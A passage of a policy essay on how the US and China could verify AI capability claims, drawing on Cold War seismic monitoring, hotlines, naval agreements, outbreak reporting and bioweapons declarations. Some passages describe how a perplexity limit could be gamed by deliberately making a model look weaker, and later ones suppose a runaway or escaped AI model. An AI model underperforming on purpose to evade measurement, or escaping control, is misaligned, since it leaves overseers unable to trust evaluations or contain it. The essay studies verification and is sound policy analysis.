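perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 25 per cent, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Measuring it requires no people to grade answers and no dangerous questions, which makes it attractive to governments that distrust each other.

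But it can mislead even before anyone cheats. Suppose two models predict the same article equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600. One model's software divides the article into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,000:

exp(2,600 ÷ 1,300) ≈ 7.4

exp(2,600 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 13.5

The second model looks much worse, though the two are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The two sides would still have to agree on which text to use, since a model trained mostly on Chinese would do badly on English novels.

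Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised more serious objections on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success. A laboratory that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and train it to hack instead, making it more dangerous with perhaps little change in its perplexity.

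A developer could also easily game the limit by making its model look worse than it is. It could train the model to be slightly less sure of every prediction, which would raise its perplexity and do little harm to its other abilities.

Even a number this simple can reveal secrets. In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted the company's internal code. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the code, but the evaluator METR used the record to calculate that the models' loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A Chinese developer could therefore use the figures to judge OpenAI's pace but could not verify them.

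### Four ways to make a result credible

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | Anyone with access to the model can get the same score | The questions and the score | In wide use |
| Neutral third-party testers | Someone with no stake in the result obtained it | A lot to the tester, a summary to the rival | In use, but no tester has the trust of both Washington and Beijing |
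| Secure facilities | Agreed questions went to an agreed model and produced the score | The score, and perhaps details of the equipment | Early trials |
| Cryptographic proofs | A hidden model produced the score | The score and a fingerprint of the model | Possible for small models, costly for large ones |

Outsiders can already use public test sets to catch some errors in reported results. Epoch AI reran a set of graduate-level science questions and compared its results with what developers had reported. Google reported 86.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI got 84.8. For Alibaba's Qwen 3, the figures were 71.1 and 70.7. Both differences were well within the margin of error, so both the American and the Chinese company had reported fairly on this test. The drawback is that public questions end up in training data.

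A tester can keep its questions secret and still prove that it didn't change them afterwards. Before the test, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the full set of questions. Changing even one letter would produce a different hash. Once the results are out, the tester releases the questions, and anyone can check that they match the hash. CAISI could do this with its private software test, but it would need new questions each time.

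A neutral tester could see more than either rival would show the other. Singapore might be acceptable to both, since its institute has led joint tests and run them in Mandarin. However, the institute belongs to a network that excludes China. Spies from both sides would target the tester's staff, and a developer would have to believe that the staff could keep its secrets.

Competitors can also test each other directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published what they found. The two companies have also come close to an agreement on mutual tests. Both are subject to the same courts, which could punish a breach of contract, but an American and a Chinese laboratory would have no shared courts to do this.

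In a secure facility, the developer supplies the model's weights and the tester supplies the questions. The test runs inside a sealed computer that releases only the agreed result, so neither side sees what the other brought. Bucknall and colleagues report early trials that kept the test questions private in this way. Some modern chips can also sign a statement of exactly which software they ran. But both sides would have to trust the chip. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. The United States would also be reluctant to rely on a Huawei chip.

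Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip or a tester. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the answers. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A pass covers about 2,000 tokens. In the International Network's hacking exercise, an agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt. At zkLLM's speed, proving one full-length attempt would take about 13 days, even for a model much smaller than frontier models. Newer systems may be much faster, which could make this method practical sooner.

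Testing open-weight models requires the fewest of these measures. If a Chinese institute repeated the International Network's Mandarin tests, a hash would be enough to confirm that everyone had tested the same model files. The institutes would learn little about unreleased models, but they would find out whether they could resolve a disagreement over a score.

None of the four methods shows that a country has submitted its most capable model. A government could allow perfect tests of last year's model and hide a stronger one. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the country had and how it had used them. If declared training runs accounted for only 60 per cent of the computing time, the inspectors would ask about the rest. Bucknall and colleagues include methods for checking compute among the subjects that rivals could research together. But they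 warn that inspectors inside a data centre could also learn about its hardware and security, and chips are one of the things the two countries are competing over.

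## Did earlier rivals keep technical cooperation going while they competed?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades over how much to show each other's inspectors. On nuclear tests, they made progress by comparing earthquake records. Rivals have also set up emergency hotlines and agreed to report disease outbreaks and make yearly declarations about biological research, with very mixed results.

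| Case | What rivals shared | What they went on contesting | Who checked | Under strain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring, from 1976 | Readings from earthquake stations | Nuclear weapons, including tests | Each government, using common data | The work continued | A global monitoring system, but a treaty that is still not in force |
| US–Soviet hotline (1963) and naval agreement (1972) | Urgent messages, notices, complaints | The arms race and power at sea | Each side's own crews and officials | Both sides used them | Probably fewer dangerous encounters |
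| US–China military lines, from 1998 | Calls and yearly talks | Taiwan and the waters near China | Each side's own crews and officials | China often did not answer | Little sign of an effect |
| Disease reporting, under rules agreed in 2005 | Notices of outbreaks | Trade, prestige and blame | The World Health Organization, in part | Late reports and travel bans | Faster warnings, at a cost to some who sent them |
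| Biological declarations, from 1987 | Yearly forms | Secret military research | Nobody | Moscow hid a weapons programme | Some openness, little protection against cheating |

### Measuring before agreeing

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so governments enforcing a test ban have to detect small tremors in a rival's territory and work out which ones are explosions. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to do this. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 listening posts on land, which were never built. Even with that network, about a tenth of the larger tremors would have remained unexplained, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 such cases a year, while American experts estimated 100. Each estimate suited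 the experts' own government, because Moscow wanted few inspections and Washington wanted many.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute where they worked, write that underground tests were left out because there was no satisfactory way to verify a ban on them. Moscow and Washington had also failed to agree on inspections, with Moscow offering up to three a year and Washington wanting seven.

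After another meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences would never produce a working system. At Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The group's task was to design a monitoring system, with no power to negotiate a treaty. Console's list shows no Soviet expert at the first session that August, but the Soviet Union soon joined. The chair always came from neutral Sweden. At every session, one American member held a reception for all the experts at his hotel.

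The group divided its data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each tremor, giving details such as its arrival time and strength, which a station could send by telex. Level II was mainly the full recording, which experts would request only for events of particular interest. In AI testing, a score resembles Level I and a complete log resembles Level II. The Soviet Union moved cautiously for ten years. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, its ambassador supported exchanging full recordings, and Soviet experts resumed attending workshops outside Geneva.

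The first large test had already taken place, from October to December 1984, when seismic stations in 37 countries sent summaries to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. Relations between the superpowers were bad at the time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on medium-range missiles that November, and they did not return to nuclear arms talks until March 1985. The seismologists kept working throughout, partly because their work required few concessions from their governments. Most of the tremors were natural earthquakes, and neither superpower had to give up any nuclear tests.

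A second test, in the spring of 1991, included full recordings. Over 42 days, 60 stations in 34 countries sent data to four centres, which each drew up a list of events. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four lists, and about 60 per cent appeared on at least three. The rest appeared on one or two. The group also acknowledged that it had not yet studied how to identify what had caused a tremor, although this was crucial for a test ban. After 15 years of joint work on well-understood physics, the experts still disagreed about what they had recorded, so the AI institutes' conflicting scores in their first exercise look fairly ordinary.

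### How a joint experiment settled an accusation

The best evidence that shared measurement can calm a dispute comes from outside the group. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. For years, some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit because its explosions produced strong seismic waves.

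In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure one explosion directly. The two explosions had similar yields, but a Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the Soviet explosion's waves were about 63 times as large at that station (10^1.8 ≈ 63). The rock under the Nevada site absorbs much more of the energy than the old, stable rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An analyst who ignored this difference would have wrongly accused the Soviet Union of a large violation.

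Ringdal and colleagues report that the controversy over yields then ended. They give their own institute much of the credit for finding a type of wave less affected by the local rock. But that method might not have persuaded a suspicious government without a direct measurement to compare it with. AI testers have a similar problem when the same model gets different scores in different set-ups. A joint test on a model both sides can inspect would let them calibrate their results.

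### The treaty and its blind spot

Negotiations on a full test ban began in 1994 and took less than three years. The diplomats drew heavily on the group's designs and could see a prototype at work in a third test, which began in January 1995. The American data centre for that test had about 50 full-time staff and cost roughly $30 million a year. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. The prototype's software later moved to Vienna, where the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, now runs the monitoring system.

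The treaty also depended on the end of the Cold War, which gave governments a reason to want one. By then, the group of scientists had prepared a system they could use. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) stresses that the group began when there was "little or no political appetite" for a ban, and that its research was not tied to political negotiations. The treaty came 38 years after the first meeting of experts and 20 years after the group was founded.

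The CTBTO collects and analyses data, but member states decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. Its monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but smaller events are harder to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China called groundless. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. It can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far below that. A seismologist told NPR (2026) that experts could neither confirm nor deny a test, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

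Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends voluntary measures at former test sites in the meantime. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the United States has blown up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests.

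The technical work has continued even during this quarrel. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on 16 November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising on-site inspections in Namibia. But where the shared data are not enough, governments have gone back to relying on their own intelligence and accusing one another.

### The hotline and the two navies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are easier to translate and harder to misunderstand. Operators have tested it every hour, often with passages of literature.

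Leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Washington told Moscow that it was sending aircraft to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline did not guarantee honest answers. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, then publicly called Leonid Brezhnev's explanation false.

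In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships regularly crowded each other, and aircraft flew dangerously low over them. According to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and they signed the agreement in May 1972. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required each navy to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés would pass on complaints, and officers would meet every year to review them. The agreement left a good deal out, including rules for encounters between submarines, which the Americans insisted on excluding, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

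Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but relations between the superpowers were also improving and the American war in Vietnam was ending, so crediting it with the whole drop would exaggerate its effect. An episode from 1983 is stronger evidence. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, and the United States complained through the agreed procedure. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the American fleet commander recalled that the Soviets stopped after he told them to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything.

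A procedure for complaints could not settle disputes about the law itself. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow considered its own. Twelve NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The American and Russian navies celebrated the fortieth anniversary of their agreement with vodka, but nobody expected them to celebrate the fiftieth in 2022, when Russian troops were fighting in Ukraine.

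### Why the Chinese lines worked less well

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it borrowed many provisions from the 1972 text but left out the signalling system that American and Soviet crews had used. A 2008 agreement added a telephone line between the two defence ministries.

Neither helped much when it was needed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and American officials spent hours trying to get an answer from their Chinese counterparts. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call and Beijing refused, complaining that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Calls had also gone unanswered in 1999, and China cancelled military talks in 2022, so the record is fairly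 consistent.

American officials see such a line as a safety measure that matters most during a dispute, while Beijing has tended to treat contact as a sign of good relations and to withdraw it when relations are bad. Chinese officers also suspect that rules for safe encounters would make it easier for American ships and planes to spy near their coast. Pedrozo, writing from the American side in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas Washington and Beijing read the law of the sea in opposite ways. He also objected to giving China's navy the status of a global one, an argument that was stronger in 2012 than it is now.

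Beijing's agreement to keep the new AI incident channel open during a dispute therefore matters more than the quality of the equipment. AI accidents may be an easier subject than surveillance flights, because neither government wants a runaway model in its networks, but this is a hope about Chinese interests that experience with the military lines does little to support.

### Reporting an outbreak and paying for it

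Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002, and Beijing did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. In response, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. A state now has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and another 24 to notify the WHO if it may be an international emergency. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and demand an explanation, so a government can't keep an outbreak off the agenda just by not reporting it.

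This power mattered in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authorities. It asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January with information on 44 patients. The virus's genome became public on 11 January, more than a week after a Chinese laboratory first sequenced it. China was much faster than in the SARS outbreak, though better laboratories and the internet must explain some of the improvement. But China was still slow to share what scientists abroad most needed, and the WHO could not compel it to do so.

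South Africa did what the rules intended. In November 2021 a private laboratory noticed an odd pattern in its coronavirus tests and alerted the country's public health scientists. They sequenced the virus within days, and the government reported a new variant, later named Omicron, to the WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon followed. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing" the country for its skill in sequencing. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, which showed that it had reached Europe before the bans.

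The regulations discourage travel restrictions that go further than the evidence justifies, and they require governments to explain such restrictions. But no one can penalise a government that ignores these rules. Britain lifted its ban after about three weeks and the United States after about five, by which time southern Africa had lost much of its holiday season.

South Africa's scientists reported two more variants in the spring of 2022, despite the risk to tourism, because they had professional reasons to publish. An official deciding whether to tell a rival that a national AI company has lost control of a model may not have such reasons. The damage to reporting is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the reports that governments were too afraid to send. The same difficulty arises in Ding's model of AI warnings when laboratories stay silent.

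### Forms that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. From 1991 the declarations also covered past weapons programmes and current defence research. Members are politically expected to submit them but face no penalty if they don't.

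By the mid-1990s only about half of the members had ever submitted a form. Roughly 40 per cent submitted one each year in the early 2010s, and a little over half did in the early 2020s. Some members don't have the staff to fill in the forms, so a missing form is weak evidence of a government's intentions. A completed form may be weak evidence too, because many governments don't let the public read theirs and no international body checks whether the answers are true.

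The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug business. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. When the declarations began in 1987, the Soviet forms did not mention the programme.

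Governments learned more from spies and defectors than from the forms. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and another went to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits broke down within a few years. The transparency–security trade-off arose again in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the whole convention, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American companies and defence laboratories.

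### How far the comparison carries

Five cases cannot show how often rivals cooperate. People remember the hotline and the test-ban scientists better than the listening posts of 1958 because the first two succeeded. Some cooperation may also have lasted only because it required little of either side. The Group of Scientific Experts survived the crisis of 1983, but it might not have if its work had required either superpower to stop testing.

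The seismologists also had the advantage that they could detect explosions from far away, whether or not the other side wanted them to. The Norwegian station picked up Soviet explosions from about 4,000 kilometres away. A closed AI model sends out no such signal, which makes it more like the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, whose cause outsiders argued about for 13 years. VERTIC gives a similar warning about using the group as a model for verifying nuclear disarmament, where experts would have to examine highly sensitive materials and equipment. Open-weight AI models are the closest equivalent to the explosions, because any government can download them.

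The admirals who agreed to stop mock attacks could order their crews to stop, but private companies hold most of the evidence about AI. Before an American official can warn Beijing about a runaway model, the developer has to tell the official about it. The South African laboratory is the nearest precedent, and it succeeded because private and public scientists already worked together. An AI channel would need similar cooperation between companies and government in each country, backed by a legal duty to report.

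AI also changes much faster than earthquakes do. The group's basic design from 1978 still underlies the system in Vienna, but a hard AI benchmark can become easy within two years, so a 20-year effort to agree on test questions would be pointless. But the International Network's three AI exercises are dated by the Network within about nine months of one another, while the seismologists took seven years to get from their first large test to their second. The hotline took only ten months, but the two governments moved quickly because they had come close to nuclear war.

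The lesson that holds up best is to start measuring together before anyone is ready to sign a treaty. It applies however fast the technology moves, provided that the experts agree on how to run and record tests and replace the test questions often. They would also need a multi-year mandate and steady government funding. By 1970, the United States alone had spent about $450 million on seismic research for test-ban monitoring.

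It also helps to separate collecting data from judging it. The CTBTO can keep giving Washington and Beijing the same readings because it does not have to rule on whether either has broken the rules. A joint AI testing group could likewise publish results without setting a pass mark. A shared calibration like the one in 1988 is more likely to help than another exchange of summaries when two governments disagree about what a result means.

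The earlier cases suggest that rivals should practise using their warning channels regularly. Hourly test messages and yearly naval meetings got people on both sides into the habit of answering, which never happened on the US–China lines. Countries that send warnings also need protection, and the Omicron case suggests that a general promise not to overreact is too weak. Governments could agree in advance how they would help a country that reported an escaped model, such as by sending engineers or blocking the servers the model was using, and which sanctions they would not impose.

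Yearly declarations are the easiest measure to copy but probably the least reassuring. They can show who to call and which laboratories exist, and a false answer may become embarrassing later. But the Soviet Union submitted declarations while it was making weapons, so the United States and China would need other evidence, such as reproducible test results or protected reports from insiders, before trusting each other's AI declarations.
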